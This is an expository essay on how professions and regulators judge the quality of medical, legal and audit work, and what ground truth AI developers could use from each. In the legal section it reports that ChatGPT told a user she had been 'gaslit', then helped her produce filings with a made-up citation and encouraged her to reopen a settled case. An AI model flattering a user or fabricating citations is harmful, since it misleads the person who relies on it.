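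Insurers judge care on a much larger scale. Before they pay for a hospital stay or an expensive treatment, many compare the case with detailed criteria from commercial products such as InterQual and MCG. An AI developer can license these criteria, but they are designed for deciding whether a treatment is necessary enough to pay for, and a treatment can meet them without being the best one.

Insurers also save money when they deny care. In 2019 a federal judge found that United Behavioral Health had used guidelines for mental-health and addiction treatment that were stricter than accepted professional standards, and that the company's finances had influenced them. An appeals court later overturned much of the judgment. California responded to the problem in 2020 by requiring insurers to judge such treatment by the criteria of nonprofit professional associations, which returned authority to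 the professions.

Governments have also made insurers disclose more. Federal rules for most employer health plans let a patient ask for the criterion behind a refusal of coverage. Since 2024, private insurers that run Medicare plans may use their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and they must publish the criteria they use. Insurers' criteria are therefore becoming easier to obtain than hospitals' peer-review files, although doctors would trust the insurers' criteria less.

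### AI therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois gave licensed professionals control over AI in psychotherapy through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and to prepare treatment plans that they review and approve, but the AI may not communicate with clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. New York legislators have instead proposed making chatbot owners liable for some kinds of professional advice.

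The Illinois law exempts religious counselling but not AI systems that do well in trials. One such trial had already been reported in March 2025, when Dartmouth researchers described randomly assigning 210 adults to a therapy chatbot or a waiting list. After eight weeks, depressive symptoms among chatbot users with depression had fallen by an average of 51%, a significantly larger improvement than on the waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, and comparing the chatbot with a waiting list can't show whether it is as good as a therapist.

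Legislators had good reason to be cautious. A chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user can do irreversible harm, and a therapist who makes the same mistake can at least lose her licence. But the law has therapists judge a possible competitor, and it accepts no outcome measure in place of their approval. It also prevents Illinois from collecting results that might show whether the rule is too strict.

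### AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a supervised pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. State officials can suspend some rules for such experiments. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. The system asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history, and either renews the medicine or refers the patient to a doctor.

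Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may renew that class on its own. If they find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.2%. A system with a 1% error rate would still have about an 8% chance of passing. The check also assumes that reviewers would recognise a mistake, but physicians often disagree about medical answers. Reviewers also have some reason to approve if the company pays them, or to find fault if they fear competition from the system.

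The evidence reported when the pilot began came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations and reported that their treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of them, although their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. Plans can agree that often when many different conditions call for the same rest and fluids. Whether to renew a blood-pressure medicine depends partly on whether the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last test. If neither the AI nor the doctor has seen a recent test, their agreement wouldn't reveal that deterioration.

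Utah can get better ground truth than the reviewers' verdicts by tracking what happens to patients. It could compare hospital admissions, side effects and missed doses among patients who use the system with those among similar patients who renew through a clinic. The lesson from New York applies here, because a system that refers every difficult case to a doctor will have an excellent record on the renewals it keeps. The comparison would therefore have to cover everyone who asked for a renewal, including patients who were referred to a doctor but never saw one.

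## Legal work, confidentiality and the ban on unlicensed practice

Utah can check its AI prescription renewals against hospital admissions. Legal advice is harder to check, because most of it never reaches a court and a win in court is weak evidence of good lawyering. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reported a win by a firm approved by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. The firm may have won because it is very good or because its client had a case that any lawyer would have won.

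A lawyer's win rate, like a surgeon's death rate, means little without adjusting for how hard the cases were. New York's health department could adjust surgeons' rates because it knew how old and ill their patients were. To do the same for lawyers, an official would need to know how strong each case was, and much of the evidence for that stays in the client's file.

Most civil cases settle, often on terms that both sides agree to keep secret. Even a known settlement is hard to judge, because whether it was fair depends on the client's chance of winning at trial. Suppose a client accepts $50,000 on her lawyer's advice, when a trial might have brought her $200,000 and would have cost her $30,000. If she had a 40% chance of winning, the trial was worth $50,000 on average and the settlement was fair, but at 60% the trial was worth $90,000 and her lawyer advised her badly.

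A client who suspects this can sue for malpractice. She generally has to prove that she would have done better with a competent lawyer, so the court in effect tries the original case inside the new one. She usually also needs another lawyer to testify about what a competent one would have done, so the answer again depends on an expert's judgment.

### What an outsider can check

| Task | Check available to an outsider | What the check misses |
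|---|---|---|
| Citing a case | Look it up and read it | Whether a stronger case exists |
| Following filing rules | Compare the document with the court's rules | Whether filing it was wise |
| Stating a statute | Read the current text | How a judge would apply it to these facts |
| Agreeing deal terms | Read the contract, if it is public | What the client wanted and gave up |
| Advising on a settlement | None without the file | Almost everything |

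The first three checks use public material, the kind that made the Chinese *LexReward* project possible. Some contracts are public too, because American companies have to file important ones with the securities regulator. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released CUAD, a dataset of 510 such contracts in which law students and lawyers had labelled more than 13,000 passages, including caps on liability and exceptions to them. A developer could use it to see how often a cap comes with exceptions, but not whether the supplier in a particular deal had cut its price in exchange for a low cap. Without knowing that, the developer couldn't tell whether the lawyer had negotiated well.

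### Privilege and confidentiality

In the United States, attorney–client privilege lets a client exclude confidential requests for legal advice, and the lawyer's replies, from evidence. Work-product protection does much the same for material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. The lawyer's ethical duty of confidentiality also applies outside court and covers nearly everything she learns while representing the client.

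The client can give up these protections but has good reason not to. Showing privileged advice to an outsider usually ends the privilege, so a client who gave her file to an AI developer might have to give it to her opponent too. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users type.

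Confidentiality rules leave a lawyer free to share her criteria, but a developer can't easily buy thousands of real files that show what lawyers advised and what happened afterwards. Hospitals can sell patient charts once they have removed a fixed list of identifying details, but lawyers have no such list, and a business deal may be recognisable from its terms alone.

People who ask a chatbot for legal help may have less protection. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes two federal rulings from February 10, 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York judge held that neither privilege nor work-product protection covered documents a criminal defendant made with the consumer version of Claude. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a woman's ChatGPT material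 as work product because she was representing herself.

Under the reasoning in *Heppner*, protecting a client's conversations with an AI model can make the model harder to oversee. The conversations are more likely to be protected if she uses a confidential business version on her lawyer's instructions, but the developer may then be unable to read them or learn from them. If she uses the consumer version, the developer can see what advice its model gave, but the conversations are less likely to be protected.

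### Contests over who may do legal work

Americans haven't always needed a licence to practise law. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that in 1842 New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. By contrast, the Illinois supreme court in 1841 rejected a brief signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent, reasoning that the licensing law protected clients against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

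Later in the century, corporations began to do legal paperwork, and lawyers came to see them as more powerful competitors than unlicensed individuals. The American Bar Association set up a committee on unauthorised practice in 1930, and several hundred state and local bar associations had their own by the end of the decade. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode studied how bar associations enforced the ban, and reported in 1981 that only about 2% of the matters they handled both began with a customer's complaint and involved a specific injury. This suggests that the committees were mainly protecting lawyers' income, but the unlicensed work may still have done harm, because clients often can't recognise bad legal work.

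From the 1930s onwards, the bar also negotiated treaties with its rivals, including banks, estate agents, insurers and accountants. Under the 1951 agreement with accountants, an accountant was supposed to send a client to a lawyer if the tax on a transaction depended on an uncertain point of law, and a lawyer was supposed to send the client to an accountant if it depended on how to classify the transaction financially. The treaties divided the work and left each profession to judge its own share. The American Bar Association abandoned them around 1980, by which time antitrust law had made such agreements between competitors risky.

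In 1961 Arizona's supreme court ruled that estate agents and title companies, which check and insure the ownership of property, were practising law when they prepared documents for property sales. The agents campaigned for an amendment to the state constitution that would let them prepare the documents for their own sales without charge. Voters approved it in 1962 by almost four to one. The amendment didn't give title companies the same right.

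Arizona's courts could still judge the agents' work. In 1976 an appeals court held that agents could be liable if sellers accepted a promise of later payment and the agents failed to advise them to secure the debt with a mortgage. The agents had taken over a legal task, and judges, who are lawyers, held them to something like a lawyer's standard.

Differences between states also allowed an outside check. Joyce Palomar, a law professor, compared states where laypeople handled property sales with states where lawyers did, and reported in 1999 that she had found no evidence that lay providers did the public more harm. Property work suits this kind of comparison because a faulty deed tends to be discovered when the owner tries to sell.

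Lawyers and accountants ended up sharing tax work. In 1948 a New York court held that an accountant, Bernard Bercu, had practised law by advising a company on whether it could deduct old city taxes when he wasn't preparing its tax return. But Congress confirmed accountants' right to represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 1965, and gave their tax advice limited privilege in 1998.

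The IRS can judge tax work whichever profession did it. It can demand a taxpayer's records, and it loses revenue if it accepts a return that understates the tax owed. Tax advice therefore has a well-informed outside evaluator, which most contract advice lacks. The IRS also has a reason to read the law against the taxpayer, though the taxpayer can challenge its decision in court. Because tax returns are confidential, an AI developer can't simply copy the IRS's decisions.

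Accountants have more recently won the right to own an American law firm. In 2000 the American Bar Association refused to let lawyers share fees with accountants in joint firms. Arizona dropped its ban on outside ownership of law firms in 2021, and in February 2025 its supreme court licensed KPMG Law US, the first American law firm owned by one of the four largest accounting firms. Lawyers still do the legal work, and the court licenses the firm and disciplines its lawyers. KPMG now has a commercial reason to measure how good that work is, but also a reason to keep the results private.

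### Trials, file reviews and complaints

Randomised trials can test legal help without access to the lawyer's file, as they did with psychotherapy. In 2016 James Greiner and Andrea Matthews published a search for such trials in the American legal profession. They found only a few dozen, whereas medicine has many thousands, and attributed much of the shortage to resistance from lawyers and judges.

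The results of the existing trials vary. In a 2012 trial, Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak studied 207 people who were appealing over unemployment benefits, some of whom were offered representation by a Harvard legal-aid office. About 76% of those who received an offer won, compared with 72% of the others, and the offer delayed the decision by about two weeks. The difference in win rates could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a benefit of ten percentage points. Many people in the comparison group had found help elsewhere.

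In a second trial, Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy studied 129 eviction cases in Massachusetts. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered only limited help. So lawyers can make a large difference, but clients and AI developers can't assume they do in every kind of case.

A legal-aid office that already turns people away can hold a lottery among applicants with similar needs and still help as many of them. This answers an objection legal-aid lawyers sometimes raise, that a lottery is unfair to the people who need help most. The larger limit is that randomized trials need a clear result, such as keeping a home, and many people with similar problems, so they don't suit work like negotiating a merger, which has neither.

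Trials may also measure practical skills that question-and-answer tests miss. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) cites research showing that lawyers' advantage comes from their ability to handle procedures and institutional relationships, not from abstract knowledge of the law. If so, an AI system could answer legal questions better than any lawyer and still be less help than a lawyer to a tenant in a crowded housing court.

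Reviewers can learn more when the organisation that pays for the work has access to the files. A 2003 study by Richard Moorhead, Avrom Sherr and Alan Paterson compared solicitors with nonlawyer advisers doing the same kinds of legal-aid work in England and Wales. Experienced practitioners reviewed case files, and researchers posed as clients. The nonlawyers generally did better, and specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did. The reviewers still used professional criteria, but they didn't simply favour the licensed profession, and confidentiality didn't stop them from judging the work. A government that pays for legal aid could require AI providers to accept similar reviews.

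Utah has relied heavily on complaints, which are easier to collect. Since 2020 its supreme court has run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised experiment in which approved businesses may have nonlawyer owners and sometimes use nonlawyers or software to give legal help. The businesses report complaints to an oversight office, which looks for clients who got a bad legal result, lost rights through ignorance or bad advice, or bought a service they didn't need. In the early years the office recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services.

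The number of complaints, however, depends on both how many clients are harmed and how many of them notice. At one complaint per 5,000 services, the true rate of harm is 0.02% if every harmed client complains, but 2% if only one in 100 does. Ordinary lawyers don't report how many services they provide, so Utah has no comparable rate for them. It could get a better comparison by mixing files from lawyers and sandbox businesses, hiding who did the work, and having specialists grade a random sample. The court later moved the oversight office into the state bar, so it would be better to choose graders from outside the bar.

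### Chatbots and the licensing laws

The ban on unlicensed practice has become an issue for AI companies. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life, an insurer. About a year later, her lawyer reminded her that she had signed away the right to reopen it. According to Kalish's summary of Nippon's allegations, she showed the correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether she had been "gaslit" and was told that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 court filings, which included a made-up citation.

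Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and argues that the system can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it trained.

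Nippon's choice of law is a problem for its licensing claim against OpenAI. Nippon relied on a law written for unlicensed individuals, although a later Illinois law, passed in 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services and looks like the natural one to use. The case was still pending when Kalish's article appeared on October 9, 2026.

A victory for Nippon would restrict who may give legal advice, but it wouldn't prevent lawyers from grading AI systems or telling developers what good advice requires. The lawsuit could increase the available evidence if the court orders OpenAI to hand over conversations. Anyone could have discovered the made-up citation by looking it up, but recognising the more serious mistake, encouraging Dela Torre to reopen her case, required reading the release she had signed.

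Stanford Law School's article recommends that courts treat the case as one about a defective product. It proposes that outside bodies vet legal AI systems before release, and that the systems keep records of their reasoning and refuse to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's situation. Lawyers are the obvious candidates to write the vetting criteria. If they do, they will be setting a test for their own competitors, so the criteria should be public.

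Restrictions on advice can still weaken oversight indirectly, because a system that gives no legal advice produces no results to study. Researchers currently have many results to study. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, and court records often show how those cases ended. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that people who use chatbots have weaker or stronger cases than those who don't.

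New York's bill S7263 originally went further than a ban on impersonating professionals. It would have let people sue a chatbot's owner over any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that owners could be liable even if their chatbot clearly said it wasn't a lawyer, and that suppressing cheap legal information could bring lawyers a windfall. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), from its AI committee, backed the bill but asked for separate rules for each profession, beginning where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake.

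New York state senators narrowed *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) in May 2026. The amended bill would forbid operators to knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. It replaces private lawsuits with enforcement by the attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day. It covers professions including law and medicine, but not public accountancy.

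According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill went back to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports that legislators adjourned that week. The bill will lapse when the two-year session ends this month unless legislators return to pass it. Neither version would limit what developers may learn from lawyers. The original might have led companies to remove legal features altogether, but the amended version mainly concerns false claims about what a chatbot is.

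The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in October, in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진*, that the Japanese government plans to revise its ban on unlicensed work so that the ban doesn't hold back AI services in law and tax.

### Training on Westlaw's headnotes

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is more about access to criteria, because it concerns the material used to teach an AI system what a good answer is. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a competing search engine that answered questions with passages from about ten million opinions, which anyone may copy.

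Ross needed examples of which passages answered which questions. A contractor supplied about 25,000 memos, each with one question and four to six passages graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor's writers based many of the questions on headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Westlaw's editors had therefore, in effect, supplied much of the ground truth.

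In 2025 the trial judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The ABA Journal reported that Thomson Reuters had complained about 21,787, and that the rest would have to go to trial. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross's use wasn't fair because Ross used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and meant to compete directly with it.

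The decision may not be final, because Ross has asked all the court's judges to reconsider it, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The doctrine matters for legal criteria because there may be few accurate ways to state a rule in one sentence, and a company that owned the copyright in all of them would come close to owning the rule.

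The same court had been more permissive about private standards that governments adopt as law. In April 2026, it decided that a website had probably made fair use of technical standards incorporated into building codes when it republished them, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. A developer may therefore find it easier to use a professional standard once a government has made it binding.

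The Ross ruling leaves judicial opinions and the rules in them free to use. A developer can hire lawyers to write new questions and grade the passages, or try to buy a licence. The ruling makes ground truth more expensive but not secret, and any Westlaw subscriber can still read the headnotes. It also favours Thomson Reuters, which has trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes. The case was about training a competing product, so it doesn't settle whether a researcher may use headnotes to test one.

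A publisher owns this material and can sell access to it without the legal profession's agreement. But headnotes summarise only disputes that led to a judicial opinion. For example, if a supplier's liability cap has no exception for fraud and the client gives up its claim without suing, there will be no opinion for Westlaw's editors to summarise.

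## Auditing, confidential inspections and the loss of self-regulation

Much accounting work is easier to check than legal advice because an outsider can repeat the calculation. If a company writes off a $12,000 machine evenly over five years, anyone can calculate that the yearly charge is $2,400. A developer can test an AI bookkeeper by comparing its entries with bank statements, and a tax program by recalculating the tax from the same figures. Some entries require judgment, such as whether to record a new roof as a repair or an improvement, but the tax rules are public and the invoice shows what the builder did.

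An auditor examines part of a company's records and then gives an opinion on whether its accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to influence an investor. Most large companies receive a clean, or favourable, opinion in nearly identical words. Investors can't tell from the opinion which invoices the auditor checked, how she chose them or what she did when a figure looked wrong.

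### Why a clean record proves little

Most companies' accounts contain no material error, so even a useless audit usually does no visible harm. Suppose 5% of companies draw up materially wrong accounts. A careful auditor catches 80% of these errors and has them corrected, while a careless one catches 20%. Half of the missed errors later come to light and cause a scandal, so a scandal follows 0.5% of careful audits and 2% of careless ones. An investor who initially thought the auditor equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the chance that she was careful to only 50.4% if no scandal follows, but lower it to 20% if one does.

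A scandal often begins with a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The restatement shows that the auditor missed an error, but even a careful auditor can miss one if managers forge documents or hide a contract. Enforcement cases reveal more, because investigators can obtain the auditor's files and explain what the auditor failed to do. But regulators can pursue only some cases, so a year with few of them may just mean that there were fewer investigators. Neither restatements nor enforcement cases reveal a careless audit when the accounts were accurate.

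Researchers therefore combine several indirect signs of audit quality. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* used four: restatements, unusual adjustments for income and costs that haven't yet involved cash, profits that barely meet analysts' forecasts, and auditors' warnings that a company may fail. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, a company may barely meet a forecast because the forecast was accurate.

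### From peer review to a public regulator

For 25 years American accountants judged these audits themselves. In 1977 their professional institute set up a peer-review programme as an alternative to legislation. The Public Oversight Board's *POB Annual Report* (2002) describes a system in which accountants from outside a firm tested whether it followed its own quality controls. The reviewers had expertise and access that people outside the profession lacked. They also had some reason to be lenient, because their own firms would be reviewed in turn.

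The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. A few weeks later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, published a favourable peer review of its work by Deloitte, a competitor. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped all audit work by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions.

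The Public Oversight Board, which supervised peer review, closed on May 1, 2002. In July Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which a senator described in the Congressional Record (2002) as ending the profession's self-regulation. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect firms and punish violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget.

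After accountants lost the authority to judge their own profession's audits of public companies, the government still needed accountants to do that work. The new board initially adopted the profession's existing standards and hired many inspectors from audit firms. The Act reserves exactly two of the board's five seats for certified accountants.

Studies disagree about whether the public learned more under the new system. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that audit clients didn't treat the board's reports as useful signals of quality. Peer reviews had been informative mainly because they included material that the board's inspectors keep private. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared both kinds of report with its four signs of audit quality and found the opposite. The board's reports distinguished better auditors from worse ones, while peer reviewers'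 opinions didn't. The two results are compatible if clients care about a firm's quality controls, which the board's public reports mostly leave out. Peer review also lost some of its value after 2002 because its scope narrowed. The board used peer reviews to pick out weaker firms for inspection, and Lennox and Pittman found that many firms then left the programme.

### What inspectors publish and what they keep secret

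*Title 15* of the U.S. Code requires yearly inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies and inspections of the rest at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers (the auditors' records of their tests and evidence) and question the people who did the work. The firm can respond to a draft report and ask the SEC to review the final one.

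The most widely quoted findings are in Part I.A of each report, which covers audits where inspectors thought the firm hadn't obtained enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. One report from the PCAOB (2026) placed three of Deloitte's 64 inspected audits there, all for faulty work on the client's revenue. The reports don't name the clients. A client's accounts may still be accurate, since the finding is about the auditor's evidence.

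| Material | Can the public see it? | Who else can see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on individual audits | Yes, without the client's name | Regulators, with more detail |
| Criticisms of a firm's quality controls | Only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months | The SEC and state regulators, and clients' audit committees if the firm shares them |
| Inspectors' comments and draft reports | No | The firm, regulators, and audit committees if the firm shares them |
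| Working papers | No | The firm, the board and the SEC, and parties to a lawsuit if a court orders it |

If an audit firm fixes its quality controls by the deadline, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of them secret permanently. The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* presents this as an incentive to improve. The board does publish the criticisms when a firm fails to fix its controls in time, as it did with Deloitte in 2011. In September 2026, it released more of two older reports because a firm had missed the deadline (PCAOB, 2026).

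The Act also protects inspection material from disclosure in lawsuits. Morris (2015), in *The Sarbanes Oxley Privilege for Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Materials*, explains that this protection lasts unless someone presents the material in a public proceeding or the board releases it in a disciplinary case. The board's predecessor blamed some of its own weakness on being unable to keep its files from people suing accountants. The argument for secrecy is the same as for hospitals' peer review, and most of the evidence that secrecy works in auditing comes from the board itself.

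Regulators who receive the board's files must also keep them confidential, though a federal court in New Mexico concluded in 2014 that the SEC could disclose them when it sues. Morris thinks the court misread the Act. An AI developer has no right to the files under either reading.

### The sudden improvement of 2025

The four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the share of the four firms' inspected audits in Part I.A fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5%, which EY credited to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

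If inspectors make no false accusations, the published rate is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{published rate} = d \times k$$

Here $d$ is the share of inspected audits with a serious fault, and $k$ is the share of those faulty audits that inspectors detect and the board keeps in its report. The public sees only the published rate, which is $d$ multiplied by $k$. If $d$ is 25% and $k$ is 80%, the published rate is 20%. It falls to 8% if better auditing reduces $d$ to 10%, but also if $d$ stays the same and a more lenient regulator lets $k$ drop to 32%.

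In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that the board was lenient. He puts the odds that chance alone produced the four firms' improvement at 1 in 14,000. The board published a study of the previous year's smaller improvement but none of this one. It dated the four reports over nine weeks, with EY's last, while the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation is that firms persuaded the board to remove some findings, but he admits this is speculation about a confidential process.

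The board was under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and his chief of staff both came from EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about their old firm.

Inspectors haven't become lenient with everyone. They put about a third of the audits they inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, in Part I.A, and Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025. These figures are evidence against a general collapse in standards, but not against Kramer's suspicion, which concerns the most influential firms. A third possibility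 is that inspectors chose less risky audits. They choose most audits because they look risky, so choosing less risky ones would lower the rate even if the quality of the audits and the strictness of the inspections stayed the same.

In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, a June 2026 speech, the chairman acknowledged that the board's sample isn't statistical. He wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems and use individual audits to confirm what they find. That makes sense if a bad system causes many bad audits. But the law lets firms keep criticisms of those systems secret, so the public could learn less even if inspectors learn more. Logothetis said he didn't intend to make the reports less transparent and that inspectors would keep reading individual files. He also wants inspectors to draw on firms' own assessments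 of risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

Other recent changes have been mixed. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the board planned to close the office that represents investors. In November, the board created five specialist enforcement units, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026).

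### The leaked lists at KPMG

Inspections are informative only if firms don't know in advance which audits inspectors will review. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes a case in which a firm did know. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they reviewed in 2013. In 2015 KPMG hired one of the board's inspectors, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential files with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. By then it was too late to change most of the working papers.

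The next year's list arrived early enough for KPMG to revise its audit files. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, an inspector whom the board had just passed over for promotion, phoned a former colleague who now worked at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already signed its opinions on these companies, but auditing standards allowed 45 days to assemble the final files. Senior staff used the time to review the papers for seven banks and suggest revisions. They hid the reason by telling colleagues that the review was routine work on 35 banks.

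The revisions concerned each bank's allowance for loan losses, its estimate of how much borrowers won't repay. Inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work on these estimates, but in 2016 they had no comments on the general allowance, and they cited two of the revised audits as unusually good work. After the leak came to light, the board inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six of them. The comparison is rough because the board may have chosen these replacements differently, but the difference is large.

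To do this, KPMG only needed to know which audits the inspectors would check, because the auditing standards were already public. Suppose a firm has 1,000 audits, half of them deficient, and it learns which 50 the inspectors will check and repairs the 25 deficient ones. Its published deficiency rate falls from 50% to zero, while its true rate falls only to 47.5%. KPMG's repairs also came too late for investors, who had already received the signed audit opinions.

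The board got no warning from the inspection results. In 2017 Wada passed on another list. David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, called it "too good not to use". But another partner became suspicious when Sweet told her that her audit was due for inspection. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the board. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. Some of its auditors had lowered the pass mark by editing an exam's web address, and passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct.

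A federal appeals court held in 2022, in a case separate from these prosecutions, that a regulator's confidential plans aren't property under the wire-fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that judges then threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, and that prosecutors dropped the charges against Middendorf and Wada.

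An AI developer that runs secret tests faces the same danger, and the board's response is a good model. When a score rises suddenly, the developer can retest the system on new cases nobody expected it to use. It can also store the system's answers before anyone chooses which ones to grade. KPMG similarly now locks its files within two business days of signing an opinion.

### Whether audit firms know that their tools help

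Audit firms already use AI, for example to search all of a company's transactions for unusual ones. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, reviewed how the country's six largest firms approve and monitor such tools. The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) found "no formal monitoring" of the tools' effect on audit quality. Firms that monitored the tools mostly counted how many audit teams used them, typically to manage software licences.

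The firms did test their tools before use, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected output. Such a test can show that a program picks out every payment above a set amount, but not that auditors who use it find more errors. An auditor may ignore a correct warning, or become less careful because she trusts the software. To measure whether a tool helps auditors find errors, a firm could randomly assign it to some teams and have reviewers grade the audit files without knowing which teams used it.

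The FRC relied largely on what the firms told it in 2024, when their generative AI was mostly limited to chatbots and similar aids. The firms may have begun to measure more since then. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes newer FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI, which gives firms a framework for deciding how far to trust a tool's output and leaves auditors accountable for the result.

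If the firms told the FRC everything, nobody had collected evidence about the tools' effect on quality, so in 2024 there was none to withhold or to sell to an AI company.

### What a developer could use as ground truth

Public auditing standards are the easiest place for a developer to start, because they can be turned into a rubric for checking, for example, whether an auditor tested a report from the client's computer before relying on it. But the standards require "sufficient appropriate" evidence, and deciding what is sufficient for a particular company takes judgment.

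Inspection findings show how inspectors have applied that standard. The board publishes key information from its reports as machine-readable files, and recurring faults are a good guide to what a rubric should contain. The most common faults at both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025 involved testing estimates and testing data that auditors relied on. The findings are less useful as training labels because they come without the working papers, and an audit that isn't in Part I.A may still be bad. The PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* explains that inspectors don't try to identify every deficiency.

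Audit firms have much better material in their working papers, their internal reviews and the inspectors' unpublished comments. Client confidentiality limits what they can share, and they are building their own AI tools. Like hospitals, they can test these tools better than outsiders can, but they also control the evidence.

Testing an AI auditor with seeded errors requires the least help from the profession. A developer creates a ledger, invoices, contracts and bank statements for a fictional company and plants errors in known places. It can copy patterns from past scandals such as WorldCom, which inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of running costs as assets. The developer then counts how many planted errors the AI auditor finds and how many correct entries it wrongly flags.

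The second count matters because errors are rarer in real accounts than in invented ones. An AI auditor that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound entries will do well on 10,000 invented entries with 100 planted errors, since 90 of its 189 flags will be correct. In a real ledger of the same size with ten errors, only nine of about 109 flags will be correct, and someone will have to investigate the 100 false ones too.

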